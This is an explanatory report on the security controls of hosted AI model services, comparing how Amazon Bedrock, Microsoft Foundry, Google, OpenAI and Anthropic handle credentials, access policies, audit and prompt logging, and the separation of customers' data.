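# Security of Hosted Machine Learning Services and the Pace of New Releases

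## How a hosted model service works

A hosted model service runs machine learning models on the provider's computers and lets customers use them over the internet. A customer's program sends text, an image or a file through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that one program can make to another, and gets the model's answer back the same way. Customers never receive a copy of the model. They pay for use, mostly by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. "Machine learning as a service" and the newer term "model as a service" mean much the same thing.

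The main services are Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry, Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, and the APIs through which OpenAI and Anthropic sell their own models. The first three belong to cloud companies, which sell models from many developers. Bedrock, run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers models from companies "like Anthropic, Meta, and OpenAI", according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces OpenAI-compatible Projects API* (2026). AWS counted more than 300,000 active Bedrock customers in October 2026, as reported in Valora Analitik's *AWS amplía su alianza con OpenAI y presenta el modelo Ergo* (2026). Microsoft reports that Foundry's catalogue lists over 1,900 models, most of them from partners and the open-source community.

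Providers sometimes rename their platforms. Google relaunched Vertex AI as Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform at its 2026 cloud conference, according to Campus Technology's *Google Intros New Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026). Microsoft Foundry appears in older documents as Azure AI Foundry. Brady's *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (2026), a company blog post of 24 November, uses the current name.

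All of these services add models and features quickly. A company that depends on one needs to know whether each new feature comes with the usual cloud protections or gets them later. That requires knowing what the protections are and where they act.

### Origins

Cloud companies began by renting out machines, then development platforms, then finished software. They added machine learning in the 2010s. According to *Privacy and Security Implications of Cloud-Based AI Services* (Luqman, Mahesh and Chattopadhyay, 2024), these services appealed to customers because they provided algorithms, models and tools without requiring customers to build and maintain the underlying infrastructure. A typical service took in one record, such as a photograph or a loan application, and returned a label or a score.

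Qayyum, Ijaz and colleagues (2020) found just 31 articles in their review of research on the security of cloud-hosted models, and 19 of those dealt only with attacks. By then, researchers had shown that someone who could only send queries might copy a model or work out whether a particular record had been in its training data.

Those risks carried over to language models, which also brought new ones. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) identifies three differences that affect security. First, the interface is ordinary language, so instructions and data arrive through the same channel. Second, the provider must protect the model as an asset, but users may also turn it against the provider. Third, customers share the service much more closely, because one server works on several customers' requests at once and keeps intermediate results in memory. Those results can leak,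 a risk that does not arise with a classifier that keeps nothing after answering a query.

### The parties

Several parties can be involved in answering a single request. The provider runs the servers and the API. The model developer may be a different company, as Anthropic is on Amazon Bedrock. The customer builds an application on the API, and is also called a tenant because many customers share the same service and often the same machines. End users type into the customer's application. Sometimes a reseller or gateway passes requests between the customer and the provider.

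In Zhou and colleagues' scheme, the provider controls the model, the servers and the metered interface. The customer controls the application and so decides what goes into each prompt. Prompts often include web pages and documents that neither company wrote.

On the cloud platforms, the split of responsibilities also depends on the model. Microsoft divides Foundry's catalogue into two groups. It hosts, sells and supports the first group itself, under its own product terms, and promises that prompts to those models do not reach OpenAI or any other developer. The second group comes from partners and the community, and the developer sets the licence terms and price and usually provides support. Claude, Anthropic's model family, is in the second group. A post on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, citing the company's documentation, describes Anthropic as the processor of prompts and answers,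 on infrastructure it manages, while Microsoft handles identity, billing and the API. If that is right, the model a customer chooses from the catalogue can determine which company processes their text.

Customers know least about the model they are using when they go through a reseller. The reseller claims that its model comes from a particular provider, but Zhou and colleagues point out that the customer cannot verify which model answered without some additional mechanism.

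### One request, step by step

Four security controls act on a request. Access control limits who can use the service, isolation keeps tenants separate, logging gives the customer a record, and abuse monitoring checks for prohibited use on the provider's behalf. A request might come, for example, from an insurer's tool that summarises claim letters using a model on Bedrock.

The tool first needs an address to call, and Bedrock has two, named bedrock-runtime and bedrock-mantle. According to AWS's *Inference endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*, both connect to the same serving engine but offer different features. AWS recommends bedrock-runtime for most new applications. Bedrock-mantle has some newer functions that bedrock-runtime lacks, such as server-side web search.

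The service then authenticates the request, which is the first step in access control. The tool can sign the request by using a secret key to compute a signature that AWS can check, so the secret never crosses the network. Alternatively, it can send an API key, a secret string that works for whoever holds it. Foundry similarly accepts either keys or an identity in Entra, Microsoft's identity system.

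Along with a valid signature or key, the tool needs permission to call the model. Administrators grant this permission to the identity behind the signature or key through identity and access management (IAM), the cloud's system of named identities and policies. On Bedrock, this permission has a different name at each of the two endpoints, so a rule that names only one doesn't affect the other.

The service then checks the request against a quota. AWS sets fixed limits on requests and tokens per minute on bedrock-runtime, while bedrock-mantle shares capacity among customers and may briefly queue a request. Google Cloud generally applies quotas to a project, a customer's unit of organisation, so all of a project's applications share one allowance. A request over the limit fails. Quotas exist mainly to share out scarce hardware, but they also limit how fast a thief with a stolen key can spend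 the victim's money.

A content filter checks the prompt before the service returns the model's answer. Bedrock's filter, called a guardrail, is a set of rules that the customer configures against content such as violence or personal data. As AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* explains, a prompt that breaks a rule gets a prepared refusal, and the customer pays for the check but not for the model. For language models that Microsoft hosts and sells by the token, Foundry turns on a filter for hate, self-harm, sexual and violent text by default, and the customer can turn it off.

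A request runs on a machine that may also be processing other tenants' prompts. Microsoft calls its hosted models stateless, meaning that they store no prompts or answers. The software around the model, however, keeps a prompt cache, which stores intermediate results so that the service can answer faster when a new prompt begins like an earlier one. It also processes tokens from different tenants in one batch. Both techniques save money, but Zhou and colleagues note that they can let one tenant's requests affect how long another tenant waits. Isolation has to stop this sharing from revealing one customer's text to another. Customers have little means of checking the isolation because they can access the service only through its API.

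The guardrail also checks the model's answer and may replace it or mask personal details in it. This time the customer pays for the model's work even if the guardrail blocks the answer. Some interfaces then store the conversation. On bedrock-runtime, the Responses API, which handles multi-turn conversations, does so unless the caller turns storage off.

The service then records the number of input and output tokens for billing. AWS can attribute this usage to the identity that made the call or, for calls to bedrock-mantle, to a project. Microsoft lets customers set a spending limit, but reaching it disables the whole subscription until the next billing cycle.

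Logging produces two different records, the first of which is the audit event. CloudTrail, the AWS service that records actions in an account, logs who called which model, when, and from which internet address. The sample event in AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* contains no prompt text, and its response field is empty. CloudTrail logs ordinary model calls by default. It logs calls to Bedrock's agents, in which a model uses tools or reaches other systems for the customer, only if the customer turns on an extra category of event and pays for it. For streamed answers, which arrive piece by piece, CloudTrail writes a second event with the token counts, so counting events counts those calls twice.

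The other record is the invocation log, which keeps the prompts and answers in storage that the customer owns. It is off by default and covers only calls through bedrock-runtime, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. If the insurer moved its tool to bedrock-mantle to get web search, it would lose both this log and the built-in guardrails.

The provider controls abuse monitoring, which looks for use that breaks the provider's or the developer's terms, often as a pattern over many requests. A content filter instead judges one message by the customer's settings. Microsoft runs algorithms over prompts and answers and may pull a sample of suspicious ones for review, first by other models and then by employees where necessary. Some of this monitoring can happen well after the answer is sent. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that AWS keeps traffic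 for some models for up to 30 days to check for abuse. AWS emails any questions to the address on the account and may suspend a customer who does not reply.

### Shared responsibility

Cloud companies divide security duties with their customers under a principle called shared responsibility. *Security, Guardrails, and Observability in Amazon Bedrock* describes AWS's part as security "of" the cloud, meaning the infrastructure that runs the services. The customer's part is security "in" the cloud, and its extent depends on the service. A company that rents a bare virtual machine has to patch the operating system, while one that calls a hosted model only has to secure its credentials, settings, application and the data it sends.

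Microsoft divides responsibility for AI across platform, application and usage layers. According to its *Describe the shared responsibility model*, the provider typically secures the hosting environment and supplies basic safety filters, while the customer's share grows towards the usage layer, where its own staff decide what to type. The same division applies to newer risks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read, like a web page or, in the insurer's case, a claim letter. AWS's *Prompt injection security* assigns the infrastructure to AWS and the application to the customer, so the insurer is responsible for protecting its summarising tool against letters that contain such instructions.

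This division assigns duties but does not guarantee that the customer can carry them out. An insurer may be responsible for knowing what its staff send to a model, for example, but one of Bedrock's two endpoints has no log that would show this. New settings can also appear before the customer is ready to manage them. Securosis, a security research firm, accepted that customers must manage data retention settings on Bedrock, but complained that AWS had introduced one without warning and that anyone with a suitable key could change it for a whole account before the security team knew it existed.

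### Preview and general availability

Providers release features in two stages. In preview, customers can try an early version with limited guarantees, often under separate contract terms. At general availability, the provider fully supports the feature. Microsoft warns that preview features may not support encryption with the customer's own keys, may not meet all its usual conditions for stored data, and may follow different privacy and abuse monitoring practices. Because these limits may not apply to every preview feature, customers have to check each one.

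Security controls can also be in preview. In December 2026 AWS announced a dollar cap on each user's or group's Bedrock spending, which would limit the damage from a stolen credential. Valora Analitik reported that the cap was still in closed testing, while Bedrock already had 300,000 customers.

### What a cloud customer expects

Most of the controls by which people judge these services are older than language models. The Center for Internet Security, or CIS, publishes checklists that AWS customers use to secure their side of the arrangement. The expectations that matter most here are these:

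- Least privilege. Each person or program holds only the permissions its work requires. The insurer's tool needs to call one model and has no business changing the account's logging.
- Short-lived credentials, which expire within minutes or hours, so that a stolen one is soon worthless. An API key with no expiry date is the opposite.
- Secure defaults, meaning that the safe setting applies until someone deliberately changes it. It is not always obvious which setting is the safe one: an invocation log left off keeps sensitive text out of storage, and also leaves an investigator with nothing to read after a theft.
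- Audit logs that cover every action, in new features as well as old ones.
- Encryption under keys that the customer manages and can withdraw. Microsoft encrypts stored data in any case and offers customer-managed keys as an option.
- Advance notice of changes. AWS updates the models behind its guardrails automatically and advises customers to keep testing them, so a filter can behave differently from one month to the next without anyone at the customer having touched it.

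### The kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence help show whether these controls keep up with new features. Providers' documents list the controls a company offers and their terms, but cannot prove that the controls work. Academic experiments measure leaks under known conditions, and Zhou and colleagues gathered part of this work in a survey of 120 studies. Security researchers test the live platforms but mostly publish what they found broken, so their reports are a poor guide to how often things break. Scans of the internet and of customers' accounts can count exposed keys and weak settings, but do not show whether anyone exploited them. Records of break-ins cover only the harm that somebody noticed. Release records give the dates on which a feature and its controls arrived, so they are the most direct evidence on pace. Auditors and regulators can look inside a provider, within the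 scope set by their review or the law.

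## Provider documents on access control and logging

The five providers publish technical guides to their controls and default settings. These guides are good evidence of what a provider intends, but not that its controls work, and they sometimes disagree. AWS's *API keys* states that CloudTrail logs all API calls, but AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* states that CloudTrail omits model calls on the bedrock-mantle endpoint unless the customer turns on an extra category of event and pays for it. An administrator who read only the first page would wrongly expect those calls to be logged by default.

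Guides also describe only a service's current state. OpenAI's help pages show how long ago they were last edited but include no edit history, so a reader can't tell whether a control was released with its feature or a year later.

### How a caller proves who it is

The harm a stolen credential can do depends on whether clients send the secret itself with each request and how long the credential stays valid.

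With a signed request, the secret stays on the customer's machine. On AWS, the secret usually comes from an IAM role, an identity that has permissions but no password. When the insurer's summarising tool runs, it takes on the role and AWS issues it a temporary secret that expires within hours. Software inside the tool fetches a replacement before then, so nobody at the insurer has to type, store or email a secret.

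An API key is a bearer token, a credential sent in full with every request. Developers also paste keys into code and configuration files and forget them there, and the longer a key stays valid, the more time someone has to find and use it. Some bearer tokens, such as those from Microsoft's Entra ID, are short-lived. A thief can use one as easily as an API key, but only until it expires.

Each provider offers both kinds of credential:

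| Provider | Short-lived credential | Long-lived key | When the key stops working | What the key can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Signed request under an IAM role; short-term Bedrock key (12 hours at most) | Long-term Bedrock key | On an expiry date set at creation | Basic Bedrock calls, but not the agent APIs |
| Microsoft Foundry | Entra ID token | Resource key | When someone rotates it | One Foundry resource, except its agents and evaluations |
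| Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform | Access token for a user or service account | API key | When someone deletes it | The APIs enabled in one project, less any restrictions on the key |
| OpenAI | Access token from workload identity federation | Project key | When someone deletes it | One project, with full permissions by default |
| Anthropic | Access token from workload identity federation | Personal, service account or workspace key | After a period chosen at creation, from 3 hours to never | One workspace, or all those open to its owner |

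AWS, Microsoft and Anthropic all recommend short-lived credentials for production, but API keys are quicker to start with. Microsoft acknowledges that Entra tokens take more setting up, since an administrator has to assign roles and give the Foundry resource its own web address before the service accepts them. In return, the customer gets a record of who did what. A Foundry key gives full access to its resource and carries no user identity, so if ten developers share one, the logs cannot show which of them made a request. Microsoft's agent service, a newer feature, does not accept keys at all.

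OpenAI's defaults are looser. According to its *Managing projects in the API platform*, a new key has full permissions in its project unless its creator narrows them. Creating a service account, which is an identity for a program instead of a person, also creates a key that can read and write everything in the project. The dialog for creating these keys has no permission controls, so an administrator who wants a narrower key has to edit it afterward.

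Anthropic's *Authentication* describes two kinds of newer key, each tied to an owner. Personal keys stop working when the person leaves the organisation, and service account keys stop when an administrator archives the account. Older workspace keys have no owner and keep working after their creator leaves. The creator of a key chooses its lifetime and can't change it later. An organisation can set a maximum lifetime, which removes the "never" option. Anthropic emails a warning before a key expires, but only for keys that last a week or more.

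Google's documents mostly use access tokens. For example, the sample commands in Google Cloud's logging guide fetch a token from the command-line tool for each call. Google also offers API keys, and some keys that customers created for other Google products later gained access to Gemini.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't operate the clouds where most of their customers' programs run, so for years those programs needed a stored key. Both companies now offer workload identity federation, in which a program uses an identity it already has to get a short-lived token. Anthropic made it generally available on 17 June 2026 (*Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation*, 2026).

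OpenAI documents each step of the exchange. Suppose the insurer tests its tool on GitHub Actions, a service that runs code whenever developers change it. GitHub gives each job a signed token naming the repository and branch. The job sends this token to OpenAI, which checks the signature against GitHub's published keys and then compares the token's contents with a mapping that the insurer's administrator wrote. The mapping might require GitHub as the issuer, the insurer's repository and the main branch. If every value matches, OpenAI returns an access token for one service account. If two mappings match, OpenAI refuses the request rather than combining their permissions. A wildcard may appear only at the end of a value, after some fixed text, but a mapping can still be far too broad. One that required only GitHub as the issuer would accept jobs from any repository on GitHub.

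Federation removes the stored key, but Anthropic warns that a long-lived secret one step earlier can create the same risk. If the insurer keeps a permanent cloud password that can request identity tokens, a thief who finds the password can use it to access the model.

### Bedrock's own keys

AWS customers could already sign requests with temporary credentials when the company added API keys to Bedrock in July 2025. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock introduces API keys for streamlined development* (2025) describes short-term and long-term keys. In *A new type of long-lived key on AWS*, the cloud security company Wiz called the long-term keys surprising because AWS had spent years building ways to avoid such keys.

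AWS's *API keys for Amazon Bedrock* defines the short-term key as a pre-signed URL, a web address that already contains a signature made with the caller's own credentials. The key has the caller's permissions and expires after 12 hours or when the caller's session ends, whichever comes first. AWS's *API keys reference* says it works only in the AWS region where the caller generated it.

Creating a long-term key also creates an IAM user, a permanent identity in the customer's account, with preset Bedrock permissions. AWS offers this as a one-click start for people who don't yet understand IAM, and recommends it only for exploration. Administrators have good reason to block it, because its intended users are unlikely to know what they have added to the account, and experiments that work tend to stay in use.

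Administrators can block long-term keys by denying either the action that creates them, which stops new keys, or the action that uses them, which also disables existing keys. For the second method, they have to name the action separately for bedrock-runtime and bedrock-mantle. On 4 September 2025, two months after the launch, AWS (2025) added three condition keys, which are extra tests that a policy can apply. These let administrators allow Bedrock keys but not keys for other services, cap a key's lifetime, or treat short-term and long-term keys differently.

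The cap's usefulness depends on the maximum it sets. AWS's sample policy for allowing "only short-lived keys" sets it at 90 days, so someone who copied a 90-day key on its first day could use it for almost three months.

An administrator can deactivate or delete a long-term key directly, but not a short-term key. To stop a stolen short-term key before it expires, the administrator has to invalidate the session that produced it or bar the associated identity from using keys at all.

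### Permission to call one model

AWS lets customers write very precise rules about which identity may call which model. The policy below lets the insurer's claims team call one model. It follows an example in AWS's *Implementing least privilege access for Amazon Bedrock*, which uses Claude Instant, an early Anthropic model:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
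    "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/claims-team"},
    "Action": ["bedrock:InvokeModel"],
    "Resource": "arn:aws:bedrock:*::foundation-model/anthropic.claude-instant-v1"
  }]
}
```

`Version` is the date of the policy language, not the date the insurer wrote the rule. `Statement` lists the rules, here only one, and `Effect` makes that rule a permission. IAM denies any request that no rule allows, so the policy doesn't need a second rule to deny everyone else.

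`Principal` specifies who may call. In the long string, which is a name in AWS's standard format, the number identifies the insurer's account and the end identifies a role called claims-team. AWS treats anyone who can take on that role as a member of the team, so the insurer has to guard the list of who can do so as carefully as the policy.

`Action` specifies what the role may do. Here, the role may send a prompt and wait for the whole answer. Streaming the answer is a separate action, which this policy doesn't allow.

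`Resource` identifies the model. The asterisk stands for the region, so the rule covers every region where AWS offers Claude Instant. An account number would normally go between the two colons, but that space is empty because the model doesn't belong to any customer. The last part names one version of one model. If the insurer put an asterisk there instead, the team could call a whole family of models, including ones that Anthropic had not yet released.

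This policy belongs on a private network endpoint, which connects the insurer's own network to Bedrock. The policy only restricts access, so the role still needs its own permission to call the model. It checks only traffic through that endpoint, not requests that reach Bedrock over the public internet. AWS therefore suggests adding a service control policy, which covers the whole organisation. It applies to an identity wherever it calls from, and no administrator of a single account can override it. The service control policy doesn't apply to callers from outside the organisation, who are subject only to the endpoint policy.

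AWS's sample organisation-wide policy denies calls to all models except those from Amazon and Anthropic. Because the policy lists what to allow, it blocks a new developer's models from the day they appear in the catalogue, whereas a list of what to forbid would let each new model through until someone noticed it. However, the sample names only the two actions that bedrock-runtime uses, so it doesn't govern bedrock-mantle.

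Other providers control models more coarsely. According to OpenAI's *Admin APIs*, an administrator can give each project a list of allowed or blocked models. In Foundry, a model must be deployed before anyone can call it. The ordinary user role can only work with models already deployed, so the main control is over who holds the more senior role that can deploy them. Google lets administrators disable access to particular models in its catalogue.

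### Private networks, quotas and spending limits

A private endpoint lets a program reach the model without a route to the internet. AWS sells this as PrivateLink and Microsoft as Private Link. In AWS's example, the program runs in a part of the network with no internet gateway, which also makes it harder for someone who breaks into the program to send data out. Microsoft's version works with keys as well as tokens. It helps against key theft only if the customer also closes the public route, because otherwise a stolen key works from anywhere.

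Google Cloud lists which of four controls each model in its catalogue supports, with separate entries for functions such as batch processing and caching. The controls are VPC Service Controls, which draws a boundary around whole projects; encryption under the customer's own keys; storage in a chosen region; and a log of access by Google's staff. A customer who adopts a new Gemini model has to check its entry, because the new model may not yet support every control that covered the previous one.

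OpenAI and Anthropic sell access over the internet, so their network controls mostly concern where a request comes from. Anthropic advises customers to set up a list of approved IP addresses to limit where a leaked key works. OpenAI also offers address lists and can require a certificate from the calling program.

Quotas and spending limits are the last safeguard when other controls fail. On OpenAI's platform, an administrator can set a monthly spending limit for the organisation or for a project, but by default reaching it only sends an alert. Requests fail only if the administrator has also turned on a setting to enforce a hard limit, and even then spending can run slightly over. Administrators can also set a rate limit for each model in a project. Microsoft's limit does stop spending, but it disables the whole subscription, so a company with other systems there may reasonably prefer to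 pay the extra charges.

### Identity checks

Providers ask some customers to prove who they are before using certain models. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes two checks, and a product may require either or both. For the business check, a company supplies its registration details and official documents. For the identity check, a person photographs a physical government ID and may have to take a selfie. OpenAI rejects scans, screenshots and digital IDs, and nobody can manually override the result. A person can verify only one organisation, which makes it harder for someone OpenAI has banned to keep returning under new names.

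The check covers the organisation, however, and ordinary requests carry only a credential. Someone who stole a verified company's key would presumably get that company's access.

Cloud platforms usually control access to models through contracts. Anthropic requires customers to share prompts and answers with it to use some of its most advanced models, and Google makes them accept a safety addendum before it enables the setting that does this. Bedrock has relaxed this step for ordinary licence agreements and now accepts a developer's terms in the background when a customer first uses a model. A company whose lawyers want to read the terms first therefore has to restrict which models its staff can subscribe to.

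### Audit events

If a thief steals the insurer's credential on a Friday night and runs models with it until Monday, how much the insurer can find out depends on its provider and on which logging it had already turned on. No provider can log the activity retroactively.

| Provider | On by default | Off until the customer acts | Where records go, and who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Events for model calls on bedrock-runtime | Events for agent and guardrail calls; prompts and answers | CloudTrail, then the customer's own storage; AWS charges for the extra events |
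| Microsoft Foundry | Changes to resources | Records of model calls; traces of agents | The customer's Azure monitoring store, at its expense |
| Google | Changes to configuration | Events for model calls; prompts and answers | Cloud Logging, and a BigQuery table for prompts; the customer pays for storage |
| OpenAI | Conversations through the Responses API, for at least 30 days | Events for administrative changes | OpenAI's systems; the customer stores any copies it wants to keep |
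| Anthropic | No activity feed | Activity feed, on request | Anthropic's systems, through an API |

Bedrock's defaults give the insurer the best start. The insurer could use CloudTrail's events to work out when the theft began, what software the thief used and which credential to cancel, but not what the thief asked the model. The built-in event history would cover a theft this recent. To keep events for longer, the insurer needs a trail, which copies them into the insurer's own storage.

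AWS also sells GuardDuty, a service that searches these events for suspicious behaviour, such as a user logging in from a new place and removing a guardrail. A tool like this can only find what the log contains, and the log leaves out calls to bedrock-mantle by default. Those calls also carry a different source name, so a customer's existing alerts for Bedrock will miss them even after someone turns the events on.

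Guardrail events, which the customer also has to turn on, can partly make up for the missing text. Each event records what kind of content the filter detected and whether the filter blocked it. If the thief had been generating violent material, for example, the insurer might learn this without storing any prompts. When several guardrails check the same message, the event doesn't identify which one flagged it.

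Google sorts its events by kind of action. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information* lists the creation of a sandbox, a sealed environment where an agent runs code, among the events that customers can't switch off. Running code in the sandbox is a Data Access event, and these are off by default, so an investigator could prove that the sandbox existed but learn nothing about what happened inside it. Calls to models are also Data Access events, as Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* confirms. On Google, the insurer would have no event for any of the thief's calls unless it had turned on Data Access logging in advance.

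Foundry is similar. Azure Monitor, Microsoft's logging system, records changes to a resource's settings automatically, but keeps the resource's own logs, including those of model calls, only after the customer chooses a destination for them. With those logs, the insurer can trace an Entra token used by the thief to one person or program. If the thief used a key, the insurer can't tell from the key who used it.

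OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* describes a log of administrative events such as new keys, failed logins and role changes. An owner of the organisation has to turn it on and can't turn it off without asking OpenAI's support staff, which makes it harder for an intruder to hide. The log doesn't include model calls. OpenAI promises to keep it only on a best-effort basis and advises customers who need it to export copies. The insurer could use the log to find out whether the thief had made new keys, but for the calls themselves it would have only usage figures and any conversations OpenAI had stored.

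Anthropic's equivalent is the Activity Feed, part of its Compliance API. According to Anthropic's *Audit Claude Platform activity with the Compliance API*, the feed logs security-relevant events across the organisation. Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed* states that a customer has to ask for it. The company reports that audit logs attribute requests made under a federated service account to that account, so an insurer that had given each program its own account could tell which program's account the thief was using.

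### Invocation logs

The insurer needs the prompts and answers to learn what the thief asked, but none of the three cloud platforms logs them for the customer by default.

On Bedrock the customer turns on invocation logging separately in each region and chooses which kinds of content to record, such as text or images. The choice applies to every model that handles that kind of content, so the insurer can't use it to log one sensitive application and leave out another. Each entry includes the caller's identity, the model, the token counts, the prompt and the answer. AWS stores anything over 100 KB as a separate file. Callers can also add labels to the entry, such as a team name. AWS fills in the other fields, but a thief can write anything in these labels, so an investigator should treat them with suspicion.

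The logs must go to storage in the same account and region as the calls, so an intruder who gains administrator rights in the account could delete the evidence. A careful customer will copy the logs to another account.

Google's request-response logging works model by model and writes to a table in BigQuery, its data warehouse. To save on storage, the customer can log only a fraction of requests. A setting of 0.1 records one request in ten, which is enough for checking answer quality but leaves an investigator without most of the requests. Google doesn't record a request and answer that together exceed 10 MB. For Claude models, logging works only through regional endpoints, so calls through the global endpoint aren't recorded.

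The table also has no column for the caller. It holds the time, the model and the full text, and the Data Access events hold the caller's identity. An insurer using Google has to turn on both logs and match them up to get what Bedrock puts in a single entry. According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, the company's separate API for developers keeps logs for up to 55 days by default and offers them only to projects with billing turned on.

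OpenAI is the exception to the pattern of logging nothing. Its Responses API stores conversations unless the caller turns storage off, and they appear in a dashboard. OpenAI built this so that applications could continue a conversation, but it also happens to work as an invocation log. A thief who turns storage off leaves no text there. OpenAI also keeps logs to detect abuse, but those are for its own use. Anthropic gives Claude Enterprise customers access to the content of conversations. Customers who only call the API get the Activity Feed, so they have to record prompts in their own application if they want them.

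### Why prompt logs are a risk themselves

Cloud providers leave invocation logs off by default because the logs gather sensitive prompts in one place, although an investigator can do little without those prompts. The insurer's prompts, for example, are claim letters containing medical histories, addresses and bank details. A thief who read the log would get this information about its customers, which is more harmful than running up the insurer's bill with a stolen model credential.

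People with legitimate access are also a risk. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *How to disable Response API logs*, a customer complained that developers who could open the company's dashboard could read everything end users had typed. They had not meant to log this text, but the default setting stored it.

Log permissions are also easy to get wrong. Google restricts its Data Access events to people with a special role, but only while the events stay in the default location. If an administrator moves them to a custom location, anyone who can read logs there can read them. On bedrock-mantle, AWS copies any labels the customer attaches to a call word for word into the audit event, so if a developer puts a policyholder's name in a label, it ends up in a log that was supposed to contain no personal data.

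Customers can reduce the risk by encrypting the logs under their own key, restricting who can read them, and deleting them after a few weeks. However, with early deletion, an insurer that discovers the theft after two months will have no logs left to read.

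## Provider documents on the separation of customers' data

Even if the insurer keeps no invocation log, its claim letters pass through the provider's systems, which may store copies. Other tenants share those systems, the provider's staff maintain them, and the model's developer might want the text for its own purposes. Providers make commitments about all three groups.

### Bedrock's model deployment accounts

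According to AWS's *Data protection*, the Bedrock team owns and operates one model deployment account per model developer in each region. When a developer delivers a model, the team copies the software that runs and trains it into these accounts. Developers have no access to the accounts, so they can't see Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts and answers.

If the insurer sends a request to Claude in Frankfurt, the claim letter goes to the Frankfurt account that holds Anthropic's software. A request to one of Meta's models there goes to a different account. All customers' Claude requests in Frankfurt go to the same account, so the separation between customers depends on permissions and on limits to who can use each cache and stored conversation.

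A developer's software could also threaten the provider. Microsoft treats models as ordinary software that might contain malware. It runs them in virtual machines and relies on the defences that Azure, its cloud, already uses against malicious programs.

Deployment accounts prevent a developer from fetching prompts, but AWS can still send them. *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), an article on the software news site InfoQ, reports that customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 had to accept a setting that sent their prompts and answers to Anthropic. No earlier model on Bedrock had required this.

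AWS has since ended the arrangement. Its *Data retention* describes the setting as a legacy option and states that Bedrock doesn't currently share content with developers. When a developer requires human review, AWS staff now do it. Accounts with the old setting still work, but AWS recommends changing it. The insurer has a good reason to change it, because the setting still permits AWS to share the insurer's text, though AWS doesn't currently do so.

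### Who runs Claude

Anthropic sells Claude through all three cloud platforms, but the cloud company doesn't always run the model:

| Where the customer buys Claude | Who runs the model | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | AWS, though workspaces created before 18 September 2026 may also use other infrastructure |
| Microsoft Foundry, "Hosted on Azure" | Anthropic | Azure |
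| Microsoft Foundry, "Hosted on Anthropic" | Anthropic | Anthropic's infrastructure |
| Google's platform | Google | Google Cloud |

Claude Platform on AWS, which AWS (2026) made generally available on 11 May, is easy to confuse with Bedrock because customers sign in, set permissions and pay through AWS. However, Anthropic processes the prompts, and AWS describes this processing as outside its security boundary. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, the service now uses AWS infrastructure for new workspaces, so Anthropic can be responsible for a claim letter that stays on AWS's machines. Anthropic advises customers who need AWS to be the only company processing their data to use Bedrock.

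In return, customers get new features sooner. Anthropic typically releases models and features on Claude Platform on AWS the same day as on its own API, while Bedrock follows AWS's release schedule.

Foundry offers a similar choice between hosting on Azure and hosting on Anthropic's own infrastructure. Anthropic runs the model under both options, according to its *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. In November 2026, customers could choose either option for the newest Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, but Anthropic offered every Fable model only on its own infrastructure. Code execution, uploaded files and some other features also work only there. By default, Foundry picks Azure hosting for any model that has both options.

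With Azure hosting, Anthropic keeps any retained prompts and answers on Azure, including those its safety systems flag for review. It keeps operational data that contains no prompts, such as safety scores and billing records, on its own systems. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that flagged content could leave Azure. Under the current guide, flagged content is stored only on Azure, but Anthropic's staff can still review it.

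### Contracts and processors

The contracts the insurer needs depend on which company runs the model. Under EU data protection law, a company that decides how and why to use personal data is the controller, and a company that handles the data on its behalf is a processor. The controller needs a contract with its processors.

When the insurer uses a GPT model in Foundry, Microsoft is the processor and its data protection addendum applies. The same is true of many partner models, which Microsoft hosts without sharing the prompts. With Claude in Foundry, Anthropic is the processor for prompts and answers. Microsoft also names Anthropic as responsible for the service-level agreement, the promise about how reliably the service will run.

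Customers can find it hard to learn what happens to a prompt when two companies are involved. In *Clarification Need*, posted on Microsoft's question-and-answer site in April 2026, Meyer (2026) asked how long Anthropic kept text from Foundry. A moderator replied that the answer depended on Anthropic's terms, Microsoft's terms and possibly unpublished agreements between the two companies. Microsoft's documentation gave no retention period, and the moderator advised against assuming that Anthropic kept nothing. Microsoft later announced that customers with sensitive workloads could get zero data retention for Claude.

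InfoQ quoted a Reddit user who said that a large Dutch bank didn't allow Claude through Foundry because of these arrangements. One anonymous comment is weak evidence of how common such refusals are.

A provider's contract can also fail to cover its newest features. Røstenskar (2026) asked in *Does Azure OpenAI fall under the DPA?* whether Microsoft's data protection addendum covered its OpenAI service, after finding a 2023 answer that it didn't because the service was in preview. A moderator replied that the addendum now applied, but might not fully cover models and features still in preview. An insurer that adds a preview feature to an approved service may therefore need a new legal review.

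The seller can be yet another company. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, AI21 Labs sells its own models on Bedrock under its own licence, while AWS sells the Qwen models that Alibaba developed. The insurer can't tell from the seller's name alone which company will process its text.

### Shared machines and prompt caches

Microsoft used to publish more detail about how it separates tenants while a model is running. A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* listed encrypted connections, a security perimeter around the computers, "tokenization of text" and exclusive access to allocated GPU memory. Tokenization doesn't protect text, since anyone with the model's vocabulary can turn the resulting numbers back into words. Exclusive GPU memory, by contrast, would be a barrier between tenants. The current guide omits the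 list, and its change log doesn't mention the removal. Microsoft may still use these measures, but customers can no longer rely on the guide for assurance that it does.

Prompt caches keep some of a tenant's data after the model has answered, in the form of sets of numbers that the model computes for each token of a prompt. AWS estimates that reusing these numbers can cut costs by up to 90% and delays by up to 85%.

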